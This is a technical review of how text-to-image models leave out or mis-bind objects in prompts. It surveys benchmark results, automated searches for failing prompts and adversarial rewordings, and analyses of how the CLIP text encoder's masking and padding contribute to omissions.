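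| Objects in the prompt | Images with an error | Share of errors that were omissions | Images with a missing object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 50.4% | 93.4% | 47% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 94.0% | 81% |

When a prompt named only one of these objects, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew it 97.5% of the time. If each object had been just as likely to appear in prompts that named several, 95% of the two-object images and 93% of the three-object images would have been correct. The actual figures were 50% and 14%. An inability to draw particular objects can therefore explain very little of the drop, and most of the failures must come from combining objects in one prompt.

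The share of errors that are omissions partly reflects the choice of prompts. The prompts were built from plain object names, with no colours or numbers to get wrong, and the only other error that Chang and colleagues report is blending. They seem not to have counted wrong relations. On prompts full of colours and counts, omissions would make up a smaller share of the errors.

Models can now handle longer lists of objects before they start to leave things out often. In the human ratings for GenEval 2, the best models almost never left anything out when the prompt named up to three kinds of object, but FLUX.1-dev still did badly with six.

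### Twenty-seven kinds of failure

In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tried to classify the failures more finely, sorting users' complaints into 27 failure modes. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand to provoke each one. Five open models from 2023 and 2024 generated the images, and a person marked whether each image showed the failure. The table gives the percentage of images that avoided the failure, so higher is better.

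| Failure mode | FLUX.1-dev | SD 3.5 Large | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3 Medium | SD XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour binding | 93 | 97 | 93 | 97 | 40 |
| Abstract concepts | 92 | 85 | 88 | 73 | 69 |
| Foreground–background relations | 86 | 38 | 34 | 52 | 38 |
| Social relations | 85 | 65 | 31 | 8 | 35 |
| Human anatomy in motion | 79 | 48 | 17 | 0 | 24 |
| Text-based designs | 79 | 62 | 28 | 28 | 3 |
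| Emotional conveyance | 77 | 47 | 37 | 17 | 33 |
| Background–foreground mismatch | 76 | 69 | 73 | 54 | 54 |
| Human action | 72 | 69 | 28 | 14 | 45 |
| Short specific text | 64 | 48 | 24 | 20 | 0 |
| Shape binding | 60 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Tense and aspect | 58 | 42 | 38 | 42 | 23 |
| Anatomical accuracy | 53 | 33 | 27 | 7 | 27 |
| Action and motion | 52 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| Spatial relations | 50 | 23 | 17 | 23 | 10 |
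| Cause and effect | 45 | 37 | 32 | 28 | 21 |
| Physics | 43 | 17 | 23 | 27 | 17 |
| Scaling | 43 | 33 | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| Texture binding | 43 | 63 | 53 | 37 | 23 |
| Perspective | 33 | 23 | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Surreal scenes | 28 | 44 | 36 | 36 | 12 |
| Text rendering style | 28 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negation | 25 | 46 | 46 | 18 | 46 |
| Opposite of the normal relation | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Blending styles | 5 | 10 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
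| Counts or multiple objects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long specific text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 51 | 40 | 31 | 24 | 21 |

Each figure is based on 25 to 30 images, so one image changes a score by three or four percentage points, and only large differences between models are informative. Colour binding rose from 40% in Stable Diffusion XL to over 90% in all four later models, but shape and texture binding did not improve as much. A model that reliably draws a white car may still fail to draw a marble boat. Negation shows no such progress, since FLUX.1-dev, the best model overall, did worse on it than Stable Diffusion XL.

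The zero scores for counting are easier to believe given how strict the prompts are. One asks for "exactly two red apples and precisely three yellow bananas" on a plate. In a separate test that varied the number of objects, FLUX.1-dev succeeded on 66% of prompts with one object, 10% with two and 3% with three. "Object" here probably means a kind of object with its own specified count, because even Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw a single object almost every time. Hayes and colleagues attribute the higher counting scores in earlier work to lax judging. They found that a vision-language model was more likely to approve an image if it was also given the prompt.

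They varied the length of written text in the same way. FLUX.1-dev got 84% of three-token texts right, 40% of ten-token texts, 4% of twenty-token texts and none of the fifty-token ones.

FineGRAIN has no category for omission, so a missing banana would be recorded as a counting failure and a missing puppy as a failure of spatial relations. The table is therefore a much better guide to which kinds of prompt models fail on than to what is wrong with the pictures.

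### Commercial models on descriptions of photographs

*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (August 2026), by Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad of the company Perle, tests four newer commercial models and records missing elements. The researchers took about 7,000 descriptions that people had written for real photographs, had a language model rate how hard each would be to draw, and kept the 48 hardest. Each model then generated one image per description.

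Two other models graded the images. GPT-5.4-Pro used the prompt and the image to write a list of weighted criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview marked which of them the image met. An image gained points for each request it fulfilled and lost points for errors such as a deformed hand. For example, FLUX.2's picture for a prompt describing a green mailbox shaped like a car earned 44 of 54 possible points and lost 17 for errors, so it scored (44 − 17)/54, or 50%.

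The grader also assigned each failure one of eleven codes: missing element, invented element, wrong format, broken constraint, cropped or partial output, wrong count, garbled text, impossible physics, wrong spatial relation, attribute on the wrong object, and broken geometry.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Unmet requests per image | Most common unmet requests (total over 48 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
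| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) | 84.8 | 0.5 | Wrong count (9), wrong spatial relation (7) |
| FLUX.2 | 82.3 | 0.5 | Wrong count (8), missing element (4) |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 65.7 | 1.4 | Missing element (24), garbled text (12) |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 63.3 | 1.4 | Garbled text (20), wrong count (12) |

FLUX.2 left 0.5 requests unmet per image, or about 24 over the whole test. Four of those, roughly one in six, were missing elements. Ideogram left about 67 unmet, and more than a third were missing elements. Missing elements were not among Nano Banana Pro's two most common kinds of failure, so it had at most seven. They seem to be a small part of the two best models' errors, but they remain the main problem for at least one commercial product.

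The grader's codes don't exactly match this report's terms. FLUX.2 drew an ordinary mailbox with wheels attached, and the grader recorded the car shape as a "missing" element, which is attribute neglect in this report's terms. When Hunyuan drew three swimmers instead of four, the grader recorded a wrong count.

The scores also call for some caution because no person checked the grading, and the grader belongs to the same family as the top-scoring model. GPT-5.4-Pro was given each image before it wrote the criteria, so the criteria differed slightly between the four models. According to the paper's text, all four models got the mailbox address right, but a table lists a missing digit in Ideogram's. A gap of 2.5 points on 48 images is too small to rank Nano Banana Pro above FLUX.2, but the gap of about 17 points between those two and the others is probably real.

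### Prompts chosen because models fail them

Scores are much lower on *GenOlympiad* (October 2026), which was designed to be hard. The paper used Claude Opus 5 to brainstorm about 1,600 tasks, ran five strong image models on them, and discarded the tasks that were easy for those models. The remaining 801 tasks average 199 words. The low scores therefore measure performance at the limit of what models can do and are little help in estimating how often an ordinary request fails.

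Each prompt comes with easy and hard questions. One prompt asks for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. The easy questions include whether the picture shows many dice, and an image that fails any easy question scores zero. The hard questions are whether there are exactly 23 dice and whether they add up to 131. To answer these, a vision-language model draws a box around each die and reads its number, and an ordinary program counts the dice and adds the numbers. The strict score is the percentage of images that pass every hard question, while the relaxed score gives partial credit. This procedure agreed with the majority of human annotators on 95% of 365 questions.

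Nano Banana Pro came first among image models, with a strict score of 23.9 and a relaxed score of 40.0. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 and 29.6, and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro scored about the same, at 15.1 and 28.4. A second run of GPT-Image-2.5 gave a strict score of 14.2, so differences of a point or less are noise. The next table gives strict scores for each of the nine abilities, with FLUX.2-dev as an example of an open model.

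| Ability | Example of a task | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text fidelity | Twelve lines of rhyme that all end in "-ation" | 41.5 | 30.4 | 1.4 |
| Latent computation | 23 dice that add up to 131 | 38.1 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Counterfactual instructions | A football team celebrates its defeat | 27.8 | 23.0 | 3.6 |
| Symbolic systems | A molecule drawn from its chemical notation | 25.6 | 20.5 | 4.1 |
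| Long-range consistency | The same hat and rings in every panel of a comic | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| Quantity and precision | Large numbers of objects, exact angles | 17.1 | 13.2 | 1.4 |
| Physical consistency | Water jets from different heights land at different distances | 13.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | A scene in three-point perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 5.6 |
| World knowledge | The right time difference between two countries | 10.5 | 6.8 | 3.0 |

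Most of these tasks test something other than whether the model leaves out part of the prompt. In the benchmark's example of a compass on a boat, with its needle pointing at the setting sun, a picture can contain the boat, compass, needle and sun and still fail because the needle is a few degrees off. The prompts about the molecule and the time difference don't state what the picture should show, so the model has to work it out. Rewriting the prompts with a language model raised GPT-Image-2.5's strict score from 14.9 to 33.0, which also suggests that much of the difficulty is in the reasoning.

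The tests of quantity, text fidelity and counterfactual instructions come closest to measuring omission, because their prompts say fairly directly what should appear. But their scores are not omission rates. An image with no dice gets the same strict score of zero as an image with 23 dice that add up to 130. The benchmark may also drop a task for a model, instead of marking it as failed, when the judge cannot find the objects it expects, for instance because the model drew something else. This happens more often with weaker models, so their scores may be somewhat too high.

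The filtering also affects comparisons between models. The benchmark kept tasks on which five models did badly: GPT-Image-2, GPT-Image-1.5, Nano Banana 2, FLUX.2 Pro and Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2.5 were not used in the screening, so part of their lead over those five may come from the selection. For example, some of the improvement from GPT-Image-2's score of 10.2 to 14.9 may not be real.

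The gap between two models can depend heavily on the prompts. On the photograph descriptions, a preview version of FLUX.2 Pro came within three points of Nano Banana Pro, but on GenOlympiad FLUX.2 Pro's strict score was 6.3, about a quarter of Nano Banana Pro's. The selection probably explains part of that gap, but drawing a detailed scene is also a different skill from working out what the scene should contain. FLUX.2-dev was far ahead of FLUX.1-dev on GenEval 2, yet both have a strict score of 3.5 on GenOlympiad.

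### What current products still miss

The best current products reliably draw two or three different objects, each in its own colour. A user who asks for a red cube and a blue sphere on a wooden table will usually get them. These products can also follow a paragraph of description with few omissions. On the hardest photograph descriptions, which made four to eight requests per image, Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2 missed about one request in every two images.

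Models fail most consistently at producing the exact number of objects requested. Wrong counts were the most common unmet request for both leaders in the August test, and counting was also a weak point in the GenEval 2 ratings. Models still regularly put objects in the wrong positions. Lettering has improved a great deal since the FineGRAIN models, but garbled text was the most frequent error for all four products in the August test. Small errors add up over a long prompt, and the best model in the GenEval 2 human study got every element correct in 35.8% of images. There is less evidence on how newer products handle long lists of different objects, where FLUX.1-dev did so badly, because none of their tests varies only the length of the list.

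OpenAI released GPT-Image-2.5 on 8 September 2026, in time for GenOlympiad, and GPT Image 2.6 on 4 November. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promises sharper details and more reliable editing over several rounds. According to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the newer model generates images 50% faster and adds animated GIFs and more precise editing. The same announcement reports that people now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. If 1% of those images left out part of the prompt, 40 million a week would be incomplete. All the test results above predate version 2.6, so they don't show whether it leaves out fewer objects than 2.5.

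## Finding failing prompts automatically, and failures caused by small wording changes

Testing a model on a fixed list of prompts mostly finds the failures that the list's writers thought to test. GenEval has 553 prompts, and FineGRAIN covers 27 kinds of failure that users had already complained about. Yet a vocabulary of 758 objects and 437 attributes gives more than 330,000 pairs, even before adding a second attribute or object. Long prompts also make it hard to identify the cause of a failure. If a model leaves out the sheep from a scene with seven purple flamingos and five metal croissants, the score doesn't show which of the other words caused the problem. Since 2023, researchers have therefore written programs that search for failing prompts.

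### Searching through objects and attributes

The vocabulary above comes from *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A language model drafted it and rejected implausible pairs, and the researchers added common terms from two existing datasets. Their program, FailureAtlas, arranges combinations of objects and attributes in a tree. The first layer has objects alone, such as "table", the second adds one attribute ("wooden table"), and the third adds another. The three layers contain about 7.36 million combinations.

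The program turns a combination into a plain prompt, generates 25 images, and has a vision-language model answer multiple-choice questions about each one. If fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt, the combination counts as a failure.

Testing every combination would take 184 million images per model, so FailureAtlas uses two shortcuts. One is to skip all the longer combinations that build on a failed one. If "table" fails, it never tries "wooden table". For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this left 4.2% of the third layer to test. Skipping them also keeps the recorded failures short, because each failing prompt had passed without its last attribute. The rule is occasionally wrong, since an extra word can make a prompt easier. Chen and colleagues suggest that "a red strawberry" may work where "a strawberry" does not.

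The second shortcut is a small network that predicts which combinations will fail, so the program can test those first. This works because failures cluster. If a model cannot draw an object making one large movement, it often fails on other large movements of that object. The predictor roughly doubled the search speed. Finding 10,000 failures in the third layer for Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 12,500 tests.

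| Combination | Stable Diffusion 1.5, failures / tested | SDXL Turbo, failures / tested |
|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 162 / 758 (21%) | 91 / 758 (12%) |
| Object and one attribute | 113,418 / 134,816 (84%) | 108,111 / 150,170 (72%) |
| Object and two attributes | 133,850 / 303,893 (44%) | 331,740 / 889,487 (37%) |
| Total | 247,430 / 439,467 (56%) | 439,942 / 1,040,415 (42%) |

SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, has more failures in total even though it is the better model. It passed more of the short combinations, so the program tested it on more of the long ones. The failure rate falls in the third layer because that layer includes only combinations whose shorter versions had passed.

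Some of these failures are omissions. For "wooden table", SDXL Turbo drew the wood but no table. Chen and colleagues also looked at newer models, but only at individual cases. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a pink tomato as red, although it could draw a purple one. FLUX.1-dev often failed to make a camera grey but could make it other colours. A benchmark with a few dozen colour prompts would probably miss failures this specific.

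Chen and colleagues then compared the failures of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a sample of one million captions from its training data. On average, the objects and attributes that it drew badly were rarer in the captions. But "badminton" and "sensor" failed despite being fairly common, so rarity cannot explain every failure. The study didn't test whether adding more examples of the rare objects and attributes would help the model draw them.

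FailureAtlas puts only one kind of object in each prompt, so it could discover that a model cannot draw a blue sphere, but not that the model leaves out the sphere when the prompt also includes a red cube.

### Finding sentences that the encoder confuses

A search can also avoid generating images. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) starts from the fact that if two sentences with different meanings produce the same output, at least one of the outputs is wrong. Its system, MultiMon, encodes many sentences with CLIP. Among the pairs of sentences that a second text encoder gives clearly different vectors, it picks the 150 with the most similar CLIP vectors. GPT-4 then describes the kinds of difference that CLIP misses in these pairs and writes new pairs of each kind. One kind is a difference in quantifiers, as in "a shelf with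 a few books" and "a shelf with many books".

GPT-4 described 14 kinds of failure, including negation, numbers and spatial relations. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs had very similar CLIP vectors. When Tong and colleagues asked language models for likely failures without showing them the 150 pairs, the models named only two of the 14.

To see whether these confusions affect pictures, the researchers generated images for 100 new pairs with three Stable Diffusion models and Midjourney 5.1. At least one image was wrong for 80% of the pairs, compared with 20% when MultiMon started from random pairs of captions. Two authors judged the images without knowing which method produced each pair.

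In a later test, about 70% of 27 inputs also failed on DALL-E 3 and on DeepFloyd, which uses T5 instead of CLIP. Tong and colleagues had already chosen those inputs to illustrate failures, so 70% is not a typical failure rate, but the result shows that changing the encoder doesn't necessarily solve the problem. MultiMon can't find failures in which the encoder represents an object well but the denoiser leaves it out.

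Language models now do similar work during training. In *APT* (2026), an agent reads a list of prompts with their scores, looks for what the low-scoring ones have in common, and writes new training prompts with those features.

### Adding words until an object disappears

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAGE, which runs the image model while searching for failing prompts. It starts with a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" and adds natural-looking words until the cat disappears from the image.

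To choose a word, SAGE adds a blank token and adjusts its vector so that image classifiers become less confident that the picture contains a cat. The resulting vector rarely matches a real word, so a language model proposes words that could come next, and SAGE picks the one whose vector is closest to the adjusted one. It repeats this up to ten times.

The researchers counted a search as successful if more than 10% of the images from the final prompt failed. According to human annotators, 59.8% of searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded, compared with 6.4% for a simpler search. On average, 67.5% of the images from the successful searches' prompts failed.

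Verbs were a major cause of omission. Stable Diffusion 2.1 typically did well on "a photo of a cat and fish", but when Liu and colleagues replaced "and" with "fighting", 97% of the images had no cat. The cat was also missing from 96% of images when "tracking" replaced "and" in a prompt about a cat and a bear, and from 66% when "chasing" replaced it in a prompt about a cat and a dog. Both prompts in each pair name the same two animals, so the number of objects cannot explain these omissions.

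SAGE can also keep the prompt fixed and search for failures by making small changes to the starting noise. Some of the noise it found looked statistically ordinary but produced only a background when the prompt was "a photo of a cat". Random noise can cause such failures too. For five kinds of object that SAGE had identified as fragile, Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave an unrelated image 9.2% of the time with random noise.

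### Generator errors and judge errors

Judge errors are a bigger problem for a search than for a fixed benchmark, because the search collects whatever the judge rejects. If a classifier cannot recognise cats in an unusual style, SAGE may just find prompts that produce that style. In a test with 40 repeats, only 32.5% of the failures SAGE found with standard classifiers were real. The share rose to 77.5% after Liu and colleagues added a classifier trained on outlines, which cannot rely on texture.

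The judge in FailureAtlas matched human judgments on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes. If it wrongly rejected a random 15% of correctly drawn attributes, a perfect image model tested on 25 images per attribute would fall below the 80% threshold on about one attribute in six. In practice, the errors probably cluster on certain attributes, which would look like systematic weaknesses of the image model. The predictor would also learn these errors and steer the search towards them. The 84% failure rate for objects with one attribute may therefore be too high, while the count of 162 failed objects is more reliable.

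Hayes and colleagues could check every FineGRAIN image by hand, but FailureAtlas generated about 11 million images for Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, so people could check only a small sample.

### Added words and stray characters

An object can also disappear after a much smaller change to the prompt. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that adds or replaces words while keeping the noun for the main object and trying to keep the prompt fluent and close to its original meaning. In tests on 1,000 kinds of object, the program found a wording that produced an image CLIP classified as something else for 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones. Random words did the same for 79.2% and 41.4%.

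Du and colleagues named four patterns behind the failures:

- **Generation speed.** Some objects take shape in fewer denoising steps than others, and the faster one can take over the picture. When "peafowl" replaced "peak" in a description of a mountain, the mountain disappeared.
- **Similar outlines.** Two objects with similar rough shapes can blend. "A silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather in the shape of a salmon.
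- **Double meanings.** "A photo of a bat" showed the animal, but adding "and a ball" turned it into a baseball bat.
- **Word position.** In a description of clogs, replacing "footwear" with "pistol" produced a pistol, while replacing "Dutch", later in the text, still produced clogs.

The last example is weak evidence for an effect of position, because "footwear" gives the model much more information about clogs than "Dutch" does. The success rates also overstate how often objects vanish. CLIP chose a single label for each picture, so an image with both a salmon and a feather could count as a failure. A baseball bat is also a sensible reading of "bat" in "a bat and a ball".

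Meaningless characters can have a similar effect. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, appended up to five characters to prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their program chose the characters that changed the CLIP text vector most, without running the image model. A second version targeted the parts of the vector related to one object. In one example, it added "-08" to "A snake and a young man" to remove the man.

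Random characters had little effect across 20 prompts, lowering the average CLIP similarity between image and text only from 0.277 to 0.271, while the most effective search lowered it to 0.203. An accidental keystroke at the end of a prompt is therefore unlikely to matter much, even though a few harmful strings exist. *ProTIP* (2024) also distinguishes a model's worst case from its response to random errors, and notes that earlier studies of image models had measured only the worst case.

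### Typos and paraphrases in newer models

A typo in an object's name is harder to evaluate. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) questions whether the picture should stay the same when someone garbles a key word such as "astronaut" or "horse". Changing a single letter can also turn one word into another, such as "cat" into "car", so in its tests on images, *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) rules out changes that produce a different English word.

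They found that typos can still harm Stable Diffusion models through the CLIP encoder. They retrained the encoder to give a sentence with one altered character nearly the same vector as the original, and the models then generated better images from altered prompts. But a program chose the most damaging alterations, so this is again mostly evidence about the worst case. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) gives examples of misspelled prompts failing both before and after its fine-tuning, but no failure rate.

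In *MetaLogic*, Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests on paraphrases. They wrote 800 pairs of prompts with the same meaning, such as "There is a cat and a dog" and "There is a dog and a cat". They generated one image per prompt and compared the two images in each pair with an object detector. The images differed in their objects, counts or positions for 59% of pairs with FLUX.1-dev and 71% with DALL-E 3. Missing objects were among the errors in almost every category, though Shen and colleagues do not report how many.

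These rates are probably a poor guide to everyday paraphrasing, because many of the prompts combined "either", "otherwise" and double negatives in ways few users would type. For prompts that used "and" and gave no positions, FLUX.1-dev's rate was 21%. Even that figure includes some chance variation, because Shen and colleagues do not report using the same seed for both images. Generating two images from the same prompt would have shown how much of the 21% comes from the wording. The method can also miss omissions, since two images that both lack the dog count as a match.

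Clearer wording doesn't always help. In *AMVICC* (2026), GPT-5 reworded 40 prompts for DALL-E 3 and added context clues. Overall accuracy did not improve, and it fell in one category, which tests whether specific features are present.

There is less evidence about the newest models. *PEvolve* (2026) still describes image generators as sensitive to wording, structure and level of detail, but presents this as a reason for rewriting prompts, not as a measured result. *Imag-Eval* (2026) tests typos, but only in the lettering that the image is supposed to show. None of these studies measures how often an ordinary spelling mistake makes a current product such as Nano Banana Pro leave out an object. If a product first rewrites the prompt with a language model, that step probably corrects many typos before the image network receives the text.

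## What the text encoder loses or mixes up

A generator can lose part of a prompt before it draws anything, because the denoiser receives only the vectors that the text encoder makes from the words. Most research on this stage concerns CLIP. Stable Diffusion versions before 3 take all their text vectors from CLIP, while versions 3 and 3.5 combine CLIP's vectors with T5's. FLUX.1 takes its token vectors from T5 and uses CLIP only for the pooled vector, according to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025). A fault in CLIP's token vectors therefore cannot explain an omission in FLUX.1.

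### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, as *oboro* (2025) recounts. During training, one network turns each picture into a vector $v_i$ and another turns each caption into a vector $c_i$. For every picture in a batch, training lowers

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(v_i, c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(v_i, c_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a learned constant, and it does the same for every caption in the other direction. The loss is low when the picture's vector is close to its own caption's vector and far from the other captions in the batch.

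Training a text encoder to match pictures with captions does little to make it record which colour belongs to which object. Suppose one picture in a batch shows a red cube and a blue sphere, while the other captions describe dogs, kitchens and football matches. The encoder can pick the right caption by recording only the words "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere". It would need the word order only if the batch also contained "a blue cube and a red sphere", and such similar captions rarely appear together.

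A second gap is that CLIP's training loss uses only one vector per caption, the one at the end-of-text marker (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024, *Magnet*). An image generator reads the vectors for all the tokens, but CLIP isn't directly trained to make the vector for "cube" describe the right cube.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022) and Kamath and colleagues (2023) found that networks like CLIP treat a caption much like a bag of words, encoding which words occur but little about how they fit together. These studies did not test image generators. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small models from scratch to draw two coloured shapes in a given arrangement. In one version, the text input was a complete bag of words: each word had a fixed random vector with no information about its position, so "red square above blue circle"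 and "blue circle above red square" were the same input.

That model drew the right shapes in 86% of images, but only 42% also had the right colour on each shape, and only 21% had the right arrangement as well. Each further requirement halved the success rate, so the model was roughly guessing the colours and arrangement. Adding position information to the random vectors raised the last two figures to 86% and 84%. On this simple task, the denoiser could work out the colours and positions itself as long as the vectors preserved the word order. CLIP does use word positions, so it is not purely a bag of words.

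### The 77-token limit

CLIP's text encoder accepts up to 77 tokens, including a start and an end marker, which leaves 75 for the prompt. If an object's name comes after the cut-off, the encoder never receives it, and the object can appear only by chance. GenEval's one-line prompts fit easily, but GenOlympiad's prompts average 199 words. Newer encoders accept longer prompts. FLUX.1's T5 encoder cuts them off after 512 tokens, according to Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*.

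### Earlier words leak into later ones

The limit can't explain why a model omits the dog from "a cat and a dog". Part of the explanation may lie in how CLIP's text encoder lets words read each other. It computes attention with a causal mask *M*:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T + M}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i. \end{cases}$$

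The softmax turns $-\infty$ into a weight of zero, so each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The vector for "dog" therefore carries some information about the earlier token "cat", but not the reverse.

Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, measured the consequences in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They wrote 400 prompts of the form "a cat and a dog" with pairs drawn from 17 animals, then swapped the order of the animals while keeping the same seed. They also repeated the original prompts with some of the vectors masked from the denoiser. In the table, "cat" and "dog" stand for the first and second animal in the original prompt, and the figures are percentages of images.

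| Animals in the image | Original prompt | Order swapped | "A cat and" masked | "And a dog" masked | All words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 12.25 | 11.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Only the cat | 46.00 | 21.75 | 3.00 | 89.00 | 33.25 |
| Only the dog | 20.00 | 47.00 | 82.00 | 1.75 | 42.00 |
| A blend, alone or beside another animal | 20.25 | 18.75 | 9.00 | 4.25 | 17.75 |
| Neither | 1.50 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 4.50 | 4.00 |

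The counts come from an object detector, which recorded a blend when the boxes for the two animals overlapped by more than 90%. It agreed with people on 81% of 400 images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The effect of word order is much larger. With the same animals and seeds, the animal named first was more than twice as likely to appear alone as the one named second.

The masking test gives some support to the idea of leakage. When "a cat and" is masked, the denoiser still has the vector for "dog", which was computed partly from "cat", and 9% of images contain a blend. When "and a dog" is masked, the remaining vector for "cat" contains no information from "dog", and blends fall to 4.25%. But the trace of "cat" in the "dog" vector is weak, since an intact cat appears in under 6% of images when the vector for "cat" is masked.

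Even with the vectors for every word masked, 96% of images showed at least one of the animals or a blend. The end marker and padding come after all the words, so their vectors can carry information from the whole prompt. Images made from these remaining vectors favoured the second animal over the first, by 42% to 33%. Chen, Tseng and colleagues attribute the bias towards the first animal to its information accumulating in every later token, but if so, the remaining vectors should favour the first animal too. The first animal's advantage seems to come mainly from the word vectors.

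They then replaced the vector for "dog" with one taken from "a photo of a dog", which carried no information from "cat". The dog now appeared alone in 30% of images instead of 20%, so leakage explains part of the bias. However, both animals appeared together in only 7% of images, down from 12.25%, so removing the leakage did not stop the model from leaving an animal out. With three animals, the model drew all three in at most 1% of images, whatever their order.

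*DiT-Air* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested the mask more directly by training two versions of CLIP, one with a causal mask and one in which every word could attend to every other. The same image model was then trained with each. Removing the mask raised the GenEval score from 68.3 to 70.4 and the T2I-CompBench score from 50.6 to 51.4, which are small gains given how serious the flaw seemed. The mask may do more harm in Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose text vectors stay fixed during denoising. DiT-Air's denoiser processes text and image tokens together, so it can still update the vector for "cat" using information from "dog".

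### What the padding carries

Stable Diffusion fills the unused places in the 77-token table with extra end markers, so a five-word prompt has 70 of them. Yu, Luo and colleagues note in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) that CLIP does not mask this padding, so the padding absorbs information from the words. When they masked different vectors, the word vectors mattered more than an equal number of padding vectors, and padding mattered less the further it was from the words. They concluded that words mostly carry the picture's content and padding mostly its style.

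Zhuang, Hu and Gao found that padding can also determine an object's colour. They encoded prompts such as "black sheep" and "blue apple", then replaced some of the vectors with ones from the same prompt without the colour. In their examples, the object kept its unusual colour when they replaced only the object's vector. When they replaced the end marker and the padding, the model drew the object realistically but in a different colour. "Red chair" kept its colour either way, presumably because the model often draws chairs in red.

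Padding vectors became less similar to the first end marker further along the row. The similarity fell faster for "blue apple" than for "red chair", possibly because later padding held less information about the unusual colour. For prompts with two objects, such as a bird and a car, the attention maps for the two nouns were separate, but the maps for the padding covered both objects. This could explain how a colour spreads from one object to another even when the model has placed both objects correctly.

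### Repairing the vectors

If the vectors are at fault, correcting them before generation should help. Chen, Tseng and colleagues tried this with TEBOpt, which adjusts the prompt's vectors in up to 20 small steps. For example, it makes the vector for "dog" more like the one from "a photo of a dog" and less like the vectors for the other words in the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEBOpt increased the time per image by about 11%, from 8.2 to 9.1 seconds.

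The paper's main result is a 125% improvement in balance, which measures only how evenly omissions are split between the two animals. The share of images with only the first animal fell from 45% to 39%, while the share with only the second rose from 17% to 28%. The total share with just one animal therefore rose from 62% to 67%, and the share with both hardly changed, from 14.5% to 15%. The clearest benefit was fewer blends, which fell from 21.5% to 17%.

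Magnet, a method by Zhuang, Hu and Gao, tries to give each object the right colour. For "a red chair and a blue cup", it estimates how the word "red" changes the vectors of objects similar to a chair, adds that change to the vector for "chair", and subtracts the corresponding change for "blue". The researchers generated 2,400 images from prompts with two coloured objects, and people checked them. The score for correct colours rose from 59.1 to 74.0, while the score for including the objects rose only from 65.8 to 68.6. Magnet added about 3% to the running time. Attend-and-Excite, which changes how the attention layers behave during generation but doesn't change the encoder, scored 84.6 for objects but only 66.2 for colours, and took twice as long as plain Stable Diffusion.

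The newest of these repairs is TIE, from October 2026. Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, looked for signs in the vectors that a word was about to get lost. Their first measure is entropy. For a vector *c* with *d* entries,

$$p_j = \frac{|c_j|}{\sum_k |c_k|}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j.$$

The entropy *H* is close to 1 when the vector's entries have similar magnitudes and lower when a few entries dominate. The same noun had higher entropy when it came later in the prompt. The average increase was only 0.0033, but it was very consistent. Objects and attributes that went missing had higher entropy than those that appeared correctly.

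High-entropy vectors tend to lie close to the average direction of all CLIP vectors, so they are less distinctive. To test whether this causes omissions, Hong and colleagues rotated the vectors of objects and attributes towards that average direction. The share of objects and attributes that the model lost rose from 27.3% to 35.7%. Rotating the vectors away from the average lowered the share to 22.3%, while equally large rotations in random directions made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the encoder's vectors affect omission, but most of the losses remained after the vectors were rotated away from the average.

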